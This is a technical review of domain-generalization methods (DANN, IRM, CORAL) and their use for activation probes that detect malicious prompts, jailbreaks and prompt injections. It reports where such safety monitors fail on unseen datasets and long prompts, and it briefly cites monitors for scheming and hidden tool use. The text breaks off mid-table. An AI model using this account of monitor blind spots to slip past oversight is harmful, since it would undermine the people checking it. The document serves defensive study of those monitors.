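A probe that tells questions from commands will fail when the relation between sentence form and harm changes between datasets. Researchers have developed methods to prevent this by favouring invariant features, whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. An environment is data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital's scans or one dataset of prompts. Theorists have proved that the two best-known methods can fail badly, and in careful comparisons neither has reliably beaten ordinary training on pooled data.

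### Making source and target indistinguishable

The bound on target error suggests an obvious strategy, which is to change the representation until the discrepancy is small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this into a training method called DANN. It uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and trains a network with three parts. A feature extractor computes a representation of each input, a label predictor uses it to predict the label, and a domain classifier, like the one used to estimate the discrepancy, tries to tell source from target. The objective is

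E = L_label − λ · L_domain

where L_label is the label predictor's loss on source data, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on both sets, and λ sets the balance. Training adjusts the extractor and the label predictor to make E small, and adjusts the domain classifier to make L_domain small. The extractor therefore has to keep information about the label while removing whatever reveals the domain.

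Suppose raising one of the extractor's weights would increase the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would lower the weight to reduce the label loss. With λ = 1, the combined rate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so DANN raises the weight, giving up some accuracy on the source to increase the domain classifier's error.

Ganin and colleagues first tried this on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and rotated the crescents by 35° to make the target. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. DANN also improved on the best earlier results for Amazon reviews.

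DANN can fail because it can't measure the joint error and may increase it. In the earlier example with two coordinates, wording and purpose always agree in the source. In the target, they agree in only 60% of cases, and purpose determines the label. A representation that keeps only wording equals 1 in half of the cases in both sets, so the domain classifier can do no better than chance, and the source error is zero. The same is true of a representation that keeps only purpose, so DANN's objective doesn't favor either one, although the target error is 0.4 with wording and 0 with purpose. If training discards purpose, half the discrepancy falls from 0.4 to 0 and the joint error rises from 0 to 0.4, so the bound doesn't change.

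### Different shares of harmful cases

Aligning the representations of the source and target sets must cause errors when harmful cases are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose harmful cases make up 50% of the source and 1% of the target, and the two sets of representations match exactly. Any classifier then flags the same share, q, of both sets. Its error on each set is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share that is harmful, which is |0.5 − q| for the source and |q − 0.01| for the target. The two errors therefore sum to at least 0.49 for any q.

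A classifier that makes no errors on the source would flag half of the target cases, and at least 49 of every 100 target cases would be false alarms. If the alignment is imperfect and the shares flagged in the source and target can differ by up to g, the two error rates still sum to at least 0.49 − g.

Zhao and colleagues, whose 2019 paper also contains the example of alignment raising the joint error from 0 to 1, proved a more general version:

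ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the distance between the two sets' label distributions, and D_Z is the distance between their representation distributions. Both distances are the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The result applies when D_Y is at least D_Z.

The proof uses the facts that a classifier's outputs can't differ more between the two sets than its inputs do, and that the distance between predicted and true labels is at most √ε within each set. Adding the distances from the source's true labels to its predictions, from those to the target's predictions, and from those to the target's true labels gives D_Y ≤ D_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T. The theorem follows by algebra.

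When the shares are 50% and 1% and alignment is perfect, the theorem gives a minimum of about 0.14 for the sum of the errors, well below the 0.49 from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. When the shares are equal, the bound is 0, even in their own example where the errors sum to 1, so equal shares don't guarantee that alignment is safe.

They also trained DANN on four pairs of datasets of handwritten or photographed digits, with the digits occurring in different proportions within each pair. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The theorem gives reason to expect this decline, although other differences between the datasets may have contributed to it. A developer without target labels would struggle to know when to stop training.

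The problem is severe for safety data. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while attacks are rare in real traffic. Many prompt datasets are also entirely harmful or entirely harmless. If a method perfectly aligned the features of a harmful dataset with those of a harmless one, the error rates of any classifier using those features would sum to at least 1 across the two datasets, because the alignment would have removed the label along with the dataset's identity.

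One fix is to align harmful cases with harmful cases and harmless cases with harmless cases, which allows their proportions to differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this idea. But the target cases have no labels, so the method has to infer which are harmful, and it may align the wrong groups if it makes mistakes.

### One classifier for every environment

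Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't require the representations to have the same distribution everywhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with photographs of cows and camels. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the best way to use the background differs between the countries, whereas the best way to use the animal's shape doesn't. IRM looks for a representation φ on which the same classifier w is optimal in every training environment e:

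minimise Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, where w minimises R_e(w∘φ) in every e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘φ means applying w to the output of φ. This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They let φ produce the final score, multiply that score by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and measure whether changing w would reduce the loss:

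minimise Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

If the derivative is zero in every environment, no environment would benefit from making all the scores larger or smaller.

As an example of the penalty, suppose a feature s and a label y are each either 1 or −1, and the score is c·s. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is c² − c·r, where r is the share of cases in which s and y agree minus the share in which they disagree. A shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in another has r = 0.8 in the first and r = 0.6 in the second. The derivative can be zero in both only if c = 0, which means ignoring the shortcut. A feature that agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments has r = 0.5 in both, so the derivative is zero in both when c = 0.5.

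Colored MNIST, the test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, uses these proportions. Its images are handwritten digits coloured red or green and labelled by whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% that the best classifier using only shape could reach.

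IRM still has trouble when the share of harmful prompts differs between settings, unless the feature predicts harmfulness perfectly. Suppose a harmfulness signal is present in 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones in every setting. When half the prompts are harmful, a prompt with the signal is harmful 90% of the time. When 1% are harmful, it is harmful only about 8% of the time. The signal distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both settings, but IRM's penalty would count against it because the probability that a prompt with the signal is harmful has changed.

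### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM finds the right predictor in a simple model of the data. Each example has some invariant features and d_e environment-dependent ones. Every feature is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the label and, for environment-dependent features, also on the environment. The share of positive labels is the same in every environment, and data is unlimited.

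When the model's inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if the number of training environments, E, is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, some linear combination of the environment-dependent features will generally look invariant. Adding this combination to the predictor lowers the training error, so the resulting predictor scores better on IRM's objective than the correct solution.

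Suppose two environment-dependent features have the same amount of random noise. In the first environment they average (2, 0) for harmful cases and (−2, 0) for harmless ones, and in the second they average (0, 2) and (0, −2). Neither feature is useful in both environments, but their sum averages 2 for harmful cases and −2 for harmless ones in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments, which satisfies IRM's condition. But in a new environment where harmful cases average (−2, 0), the sum ranks harmful cases below harmless ones. The classifier would have failed IRM's condition if training had included a third environment with averages of (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the sum averages 0 for both classes.

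Each additional environment adds one equation that a false solution has to satisfy. Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, which may be why two environments were enough. The 17 training datasets in each round of *When Benchmarks Lie* would be enough for at most 16 environment-dependent features. Nobody has counted such features in a language model's activations, but there are probably more than 16, because each activation has thousands of numbers and the datasets differ in topic, length, style and source.

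Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied the case where the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs in a region close to the training environments, and acts like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With enough environment-dependent features, almost no training data falls outside this region, so the gradient penalty is tiny. With 1,000 such features, the fraction outside is at most e^(−125) in one version of the construction. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input falls outside the region, so the predictor relies on the environment-dependent features. If their relation to the label has reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

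This proves that a bad solution exists and that the penalty can hardly detect it. It doesn't show that a neural network would find that solution in training, and training may be unlikely to produce a predictor that switches behaviour so abruptly. In practice, though, a low penalty on the training environments is poor evidence of invariance in distant ones.

### False solutions to the gradient penalty

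More environments do not always help, because the gradient penalty is weaker than the condition it replaced. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* using two binary features, represented here by purpose and wording. Purpose agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every environment. Wording agrees in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives each method's scores, on a scale where 1 is harmful and −1 is harmless.

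| | Ordinary training | True invariance | Strong gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose, harmful wording | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Harmful purpose, harmless wording | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss when wording agrees with the label 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much the score depends on wording. It is largest with the gradient penalty, which was supposed to remove that dependence. The penalty measures only whether multiplying every score by the same number would reduce the loss, so it can miss errors that cancel out, with scores too high for some inputs and too low for others. Adding more environments doesn't change the solution as long as wording agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

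All three predictors score the same cases above 0, so they make the same mistakes when the threshold is 0. But developers of safety probes often choose a different threshold to control false positives. With any threshold between 0.30 and 0.44, the predictor from ordinary training would catch 90% of harmful cases in the new environment, and the one trained with the gradient penalty would catch 9%.

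Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of this failure when they trained real networks. IRM did much better than ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST, but no better on a modified version.

Random variation in the data also causes problems. In one of their examples, the invariant feature disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of cases in all three training environments. When they changed these rates slightly, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, the only predictor that satisfied the strict form of the linear condition was one that gives every input a score of 0. A moderate penalty can allow for such differences, but there is no established way to choose its strength without data from the target.

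### Comparisons with ordinary training

The most influential test of these methods is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They left each domain out of training in turn, tried 20 random settings of every method, and repeated everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

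They also compared ways of choosing among the 20 settings. One used held-out data from the training domains, and another used data from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have if the target were unknown. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, the two methods described above, and CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains.

| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All seven, chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
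|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however they chose the settings. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when they chose the settings using data from the test domain. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original IRM experiment had also used test data for this. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average with settings chosen this way would be about 1.8 points below that of ordinary training.

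The comparison is less fair to DANN, which normally trains on unlabelled data from the target domain. Here it could only align the training domains with one another. This is still the relevant test, because a safety boundary has to work on attacks nobody has seen.

More recent results are mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that on PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, IRM scored 81.1% and CORAL 83.5%, both below ordinary training at 83.8%. The newer methods Fishr, which matches the variation in gradients across domains, and SAGM did better, at 85.5% and 86.4%. However, ordinary training had scored 85.7% on the same dataset in 2020, so the apparent progress depends partly on how well the baseline is tuned.

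*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input.

In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), a method that rescales features did worse than ordinary training on all four image datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.125 before correction for multiple tests), but the test can't give a lower p-value with only four datasets. The study is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than for a disadvantage.

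The benchmarks themselves may hide differences between methods. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that their domains are not well separated, and suggests that large models may already have seen similar images in pretraining. A test on such data says little about a drastic change of setting. (On safety probes, *When Benchmarks Lie* tried DANN and six other fixes, and none closed the gap.)

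### Conditions under which these methods work

Invariance methods are most promising when a developer knows what kind of change to expect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first learns how images differ between domains, then trains a classifier to give the same answer before and after that transformation. The method did well on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where neither ordinary training nor IRM had produced a classifier that was insensitive to differences between hospitals. Those differences are fairly regular, such as how each hospital stains tissue, but an attacker looking for a new style has no reason to limit themselves to regular changes.

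Methods that don't model the change can also improve accuracy on Camelyon17. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) reports 73.1% accuracy for ordinary training, 74.8% for Fish, which favours updates that help in all training domains, and 76.6% for its own method. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also finds that Fish and Fishr beat ordinary training on its harder datasets, but it used data from the test domain to choose settings.

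DANN works only if the source and target have similar class proportions and alignment brings together cases with the same label. The rotated crescents met both conditions, but unlabelled traffic isn't enough to confirm either one.

IRM requires the shortcut to vary across the training environments while the right feature stays stable. In the source data of the wording and purpose example, the shortcut and the right feature always agree, so dividing that data into environments would not reveal which is which. Kamath and colleagues proved that if the environments belong to a family that varies smoothly enough, almost any two of them can identify the features that are invariant across the whole family. The proof covers IRM's full condition on a finite set of inputs, not the gradient penalty. They also cite an argument by Ahuja and others that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments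 overlap substantially.

Even when the shortcut varies, IRM may be unnecessary. If purpose always matches the label and wording matches it in 80% to 90% of cases, ordinary training will favour purpose anyway because that produces fewer mistakes. IRM has a clear advantage when the right feature predicts the label less reliably than the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour up to 90%. Mislabelled prompts could create the same situation for a safety probe. If annotators disagree about one request in ten, but sentence form matches their labels 95% of the time, ordinary training may favour sentence form.

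Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expected ordinary training to do well when people label inputs by looking at them, because the labelling rule is then much the same everywhere. They thought invariance was more promising when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Judging whether a prompt is harmful is mostly the first kind of task, provided the annotator sees the whole conversation. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is closer to the second, because the label depends on how a particular model responds.

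*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) takes the opposite approach to invariance and gives the classifier information about the domain, so it can apply a different rule in each. On the PACS image benchmark, this raised accuracy from 96.70% to 96.79% with one model and made no difference with a larger one. The gains could be greater where the correct label depends on the domain, as it can in a long conversation, but the classifier would still need training examples from domains like the new one.

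## Domain generalization methods tested on safety probes

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin ran a test like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's on probes for malicious prompts, treating each dataset as a domain. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's AUC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones, and none of seven remedies recovered much of the loss. A likely reason is that most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, which makes it hard to separate information about a prompt's source from information about whether it is malicious.

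### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and hostile instructions hidden in emails or tool results. The rest include business emails and everyday questions. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password, which left 17.

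Fomin recorded the activation at the last token of each user message and fitted a logistic regression to these activations. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random into five parts, then trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. The leave-one-dataset-out test trains on 16 of the 17 datasets and tests on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

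| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen dataset | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the chance of ranking a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The true gaps for the other models may be slightly larger than the table shows, because Fomin chose their layers using results on the held-out datasets.

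The near-perfect cross-validation scores are weak evidence about the probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that the label can be predicted from the words alone in many public safety datasets. On some of these datasets, a probe came close to its best score after only 32 labelled examples.

### Uneven losses

Accuracy varies widely between datasets, which the average does not show. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy in per cent at a threshold of 0.5. Only some datasets have their own test set, which measures the probe's accuracy when it has trained on other prompts from the same source.

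| Dataset | Contents | Share malicious | Familiar source | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 0 | | 99.6 |
| InjecAgent | Hostile instructions in tool results | 100 | | 98.9 |
| Safe-guard | Mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Enron | Business emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| LLMail | Hostile instructions in emails | 100 | | 71.4 |
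| Jayavibhav | Mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| BIPIA | Hostile instructions in emails, code and tables | 95 | | 63.1 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100 | | 42.8 |

The probe may have learned a shortcut from the mix of emails in its training data. When Enron is held out, the main sources of email left are LLMail and BIPIA, which are almost entirely malicious. The probe could learn that emails are dangerous, which would explain why it flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails. When LLMail is held out instead, the training data includes the 10,000 harmless Enron emails, so the probe could learn that emails are safe. It missed more than a quarter of the LLMail attacks, which is consistent with this explanation, but Fomin did not test it.

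High scores can also be misleading. The InjecAgent prompts have a distinctive tool-call format, and the benchmark has no matching set of harmless tool calls, so a probe that responded only to the format could flag all of the prompts or none. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 98.9% of them, and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe flagged 0%.

The best token to probe also depends on the dataset. Reading the last token of the whole prompt, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the later token mainly encodes refusal, because a model tends to refuse a plain harmful request but may have no reason to refuse an email.

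The held-out probe still compares well with some commercial-grade filters. With its threshold set to match the 3.0% false positive rate of LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, the probe caught 60.4% of hidden instructions and 55.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 27.4% and 28.9% for LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard did better on plain harmful requests, which its developers trained it to detect, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 63.9%.

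### Scores from 17 different probes

The AUC of 0.912 pools the scores from all 17 rounds, and each round has its own probe. A malicious prompt may rank below a harmless one only because different probes scored them on different scales. The scales do seem to differ, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But this difference doesn't explain the whole loss, because the AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA alone, where one probe scored every prompt.

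Pooling can also lower the AUC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that holding out a positive case leaves slightly fewer positives in the training data, which lowers the model's prediction for that case. In their tests on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

Fomin's datasets are prone to this problem because 11 of the 17 contain only one class. Malicious prompts make up about 41% of the training data when Mosscap is held out and 52% when Dolly is. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the bias. The gap also appears in measures that don't pool scores. On the five datasets with both classes other than BIPIA, average accuracy was 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation.

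### Directions shared by dataset identity and safety

Fomin trained a classifier on the same activations as the safety probe to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Half the discrepancy between a held-out dataset and the others is therefore probably close to 1, which makes the bound on target error almost useless here.

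Fomin then removed the 16 directions that the dataset classifier relied on most. If these directions are u₁ to u₁₆, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the new activation is

x′ = x − (u₁·x)u₁ − … − (u₁₆·x)u₁₆

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A probe trained on the new activations can't use anything that varied only along the removed directions.

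Removing these directions lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points on average. This suggests that they carried more than dataset identity, since removing only that should have left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the reduction in dimensions alone does not explain the drop.

The average again combines very different results. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, so a developer who tested the method only there would have thought it a great success, but it fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. If the average is weighted by dataset size, LLMail raised it by 2 points, so the other datasets together must have lowered it by almost 4.

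There is also strong evidence that the safety probe's weight vector, w, overlaps with the removed directions, although most of it lies outside them. The removed directions contained about 9.2% of w's squared length, compared with 0.4% for a random set of 16 directions.

The overlap may come partly from the benchmark rather than the model. Dolly contains only harmless prompts and Mosscap only malicious ones, so any direction that separates the two datasets also separates harmless prompts from malicious ones. Fomin treats the results as consistent with overlapping directions but does not claim to have shown that the two signals are causally entangled. A stronger test would repeat the removal on datasets that each contain equal numbers of harmless and malicious prompts.

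### The seven remedies

Removing directions was one of seven methods tested. The table shows how each method changed average accuracy on unseen datasets, where n is the number of prompts in the dataset a prompt comes from.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1/n | −1.0 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1/√n | −0.5 |
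| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| DANN, with a dataset classifier as the opponent | +0.4 |
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The weighting methods stop large datasets from dominating. With weights of 1/n, each of HarmBench's 400 prompts counts 37.5 times as much as each of BIPIA's 15,000. With 1/√n, it counts about 6 times as much. But weighting adds no information about which features will carry over. Balancing the classes had little chance of helping, because the original probe already balanced them overall and 11 datasets contain only one class.

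DANN, which trains a representation to remove information about which dataset a prompt came from, raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no settings that both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds. Single-class datasets are difficult for DANN because removing information about a prompt's dataset can also remove information about its label.

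These changes are in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. A better comparison is with the six datasets with their own test sets, where accuracy was 14 points lower on average when the dataset was held out. The best remedy recovered only a small part of a loss that size.

Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and does not claim that DANN could never work. The tests also leave out IRM and CORAL. The results are good evidence that simple versions of the tested methods don't solve the problem, but weaker evidence about what a well-tuned method could achieve.

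### Features that depend on one dataset

Removing whole directions is imprecise if each direction mixes several concepts, so Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a typical token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters.

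Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron and 0.1 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.05, because almost all its weight depends on Mosscap. A negative retention means the weight changed sign when one of the datasets was left out.

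Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, rising on Llama from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have been hard to spot without the retention measure, because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

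Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so a feature that detected them would lose most of its weight when Mosscap was left out, even though asking for a secret password is real evidence of an attack. Six of the features that Fomin classed as shortcuts were tied to Mosscap, more than to any other dataset. A feature can also lose weight to another that carries the same information, without changing the probe's decisions.

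When Fomin deleted 14 shortcut features on Llama, the mean AUC on the mixed datasets hardly changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features supplying the same information, and the paper does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. The deletion also left most of the suspect features in place, since 43% of the 200 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5. Retention is therefore more useful for finding features to investigate than for repairing a probe.

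### Invariance across paraphrases

A different way to use invariance is to vary the wording while keeping the label fixed. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with guard models, which are separate language models that judge whether a reply is safe. They generated paraphrases of each reply and trained the guard to give them all nearly the same score:

L = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

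Here pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases, and p̂ is a shared target. If the paraphrases preserve the meaning, removing the differences between them should not remove the evidence of harm. This avoids the problem with single-class datasets.

Using the mean score as the target p̂ pushed the scores upwards, so the guards classified more replies as safe and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target, usually a cautious one, based on how the scores were spread out. This raised accuracy for five of the six guards, and by 1.6 points on average across all six.

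Consistency across ordinary paraphrases carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of confidently unsafe replies whose verdict changed under at least one paraphrase fell from 58% to 37%, but the share among confidently safe replies rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. The larger Granite guard showed the same pattern, with the share among confidently safe replies rising from 18.9% to 26.9%.

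### Datasets as substitutes for contexts

Fomin's datasets differ in topic, format and source, but few of the prompts involve a long conversation, so the test doesn't measure how a probe would behave late in one. It may still approximate what happens when the source of traffic changes, such as when a company first connects its assistant to email.

Changing the dataset seems to affect probe performance more than changing the type of attack. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on one of six kinds of prompt injection and tested them on the others within the same benchmark. The probes' average log loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, well below the 0.69 expected from guessing. In Fomin's results, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench differed by 48 points, although both consist of harmful requests.

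Datasets can also differ in how they label prompts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested safety probes on three new datasets and found that the probes transferred relatively well, but many of the prompts they flagged were labelled harmless. The paper attributes this mainly to different definitions of "harmful". Fomin's benchmark combines harmful requests with attempts to hijack an assistant, so similar differences in labelling are likely. Part of the loss may therefore be joint error, which no invariant feature can remove.

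Fomin also did not test an adaptive attacker. On Llama, even an attacker who only wrote requests like those in HarmBench would get 57% of them past the probe.

### Training on one source or many

These losses are smaller than some that Wang and colleagues found with probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. In the worst cases, those probes caught almost no unseen harmful requests. A probe can use any difference between two training datasets as a shortcut, but with many datasets, a shortcut helps only if it works across most of them. Suppose harmful prompts are always questions and harmless ones always commands in one pair of datasets, and the reverse is true in an equally large second pair. Sentence form then predicts the label only half the time, so it doesn't help the probe separate harmful from harmless prompts.

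In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to detect true statements transferred better to other datasets when the training data included both statements and their opposites. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) pooled a wide range of datasets and found that, with such varied sources, about 800 examples from each were enough and adding more helped little.

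Another reason for the milder loss is that a large collection is more likely to include a dataset similar to the new one. When Fomin left out either AdvBench or HarmBench, the other was still in the training data. Leaving out both lowered average accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. On the same Llama model, the better of the two probes from the Wang study caught about 36% of the two datasets combined. That gap is small, and differences in method could explain it. Varied training data seems to have helped more with false alarms, since Fomin's probe flagged only 0.4% of the unseen Dolly prompts, compared with 14% for the Wang probe.

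Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tried to separate the benefit of training on varied failures from the benefit of training on a failure similar to the one being tested. For each kind of failure, they trained one guard model on a common safety dataset plus examples of all six other kinds. They compared it with six guards trained on the same dataset plus examples of one other kind each, and counted a failure as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. If variety itself helps, the single guard should catch more failures than the six combined.

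The table gives the percentage of failures caught using a small Gemma model.

| Unseen failure | Any of six separate guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 36.1 | 70.2 |
| Hidden tool use | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.7 | 42.7 |
| Lying about missing tools | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but not with the others. The comparison slightly favours the separate guards because each was allowed a 1% false positive rate, so the six together could flag up to 6% of familiar harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

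More training data helps a probe generalize only if the added data doesn't repeat the shortcuts the probe relies on. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that larger training sets narrowed the gap between an injection probe's AUC on its training data and its AUC on strictly held-out settings. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not just the Injection* trained the same kind of probe on three simulated applications instead of two, and found that its AUC on an unseen application fell slightly on all six models, by 0.01 to 0.04. This AUC measured how well the probe distinguished attacks from the same conversations without the injection. All the applications came from one benchmark, where an attack's position in the conversation and the length of the text reveal it, so the extra application repeated the same shortcuts.

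## Changes to probes and training data that improved transfer

Some changes make probes transfer better, though none works for every kind of shift. The biggest gain came from changing how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the cyberattack requests placed in very long prompts, while one that scored each prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text missed 3%. The better probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection.

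### Averaging over a long input

A probe can score every token in an input and then combine the scores into one. The simplest way is to take the mean over all n tokens:

s = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 consecutive tokens that score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input with a mean score above 0. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the mean is (500 − 50)/100 = 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is (500 − 99,950)/100,000 ≈ −0.99, so the probe misses it.

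An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, with weights it learns to compute from the activations. This helps, but enough harmless text still outweighs the harmful request. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, the score in the long prompt only rises to −0.89.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution entirely. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, does this for several learned scoring directions and adds the results. A rolling average is a compromise that averages the scores in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

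| Input | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
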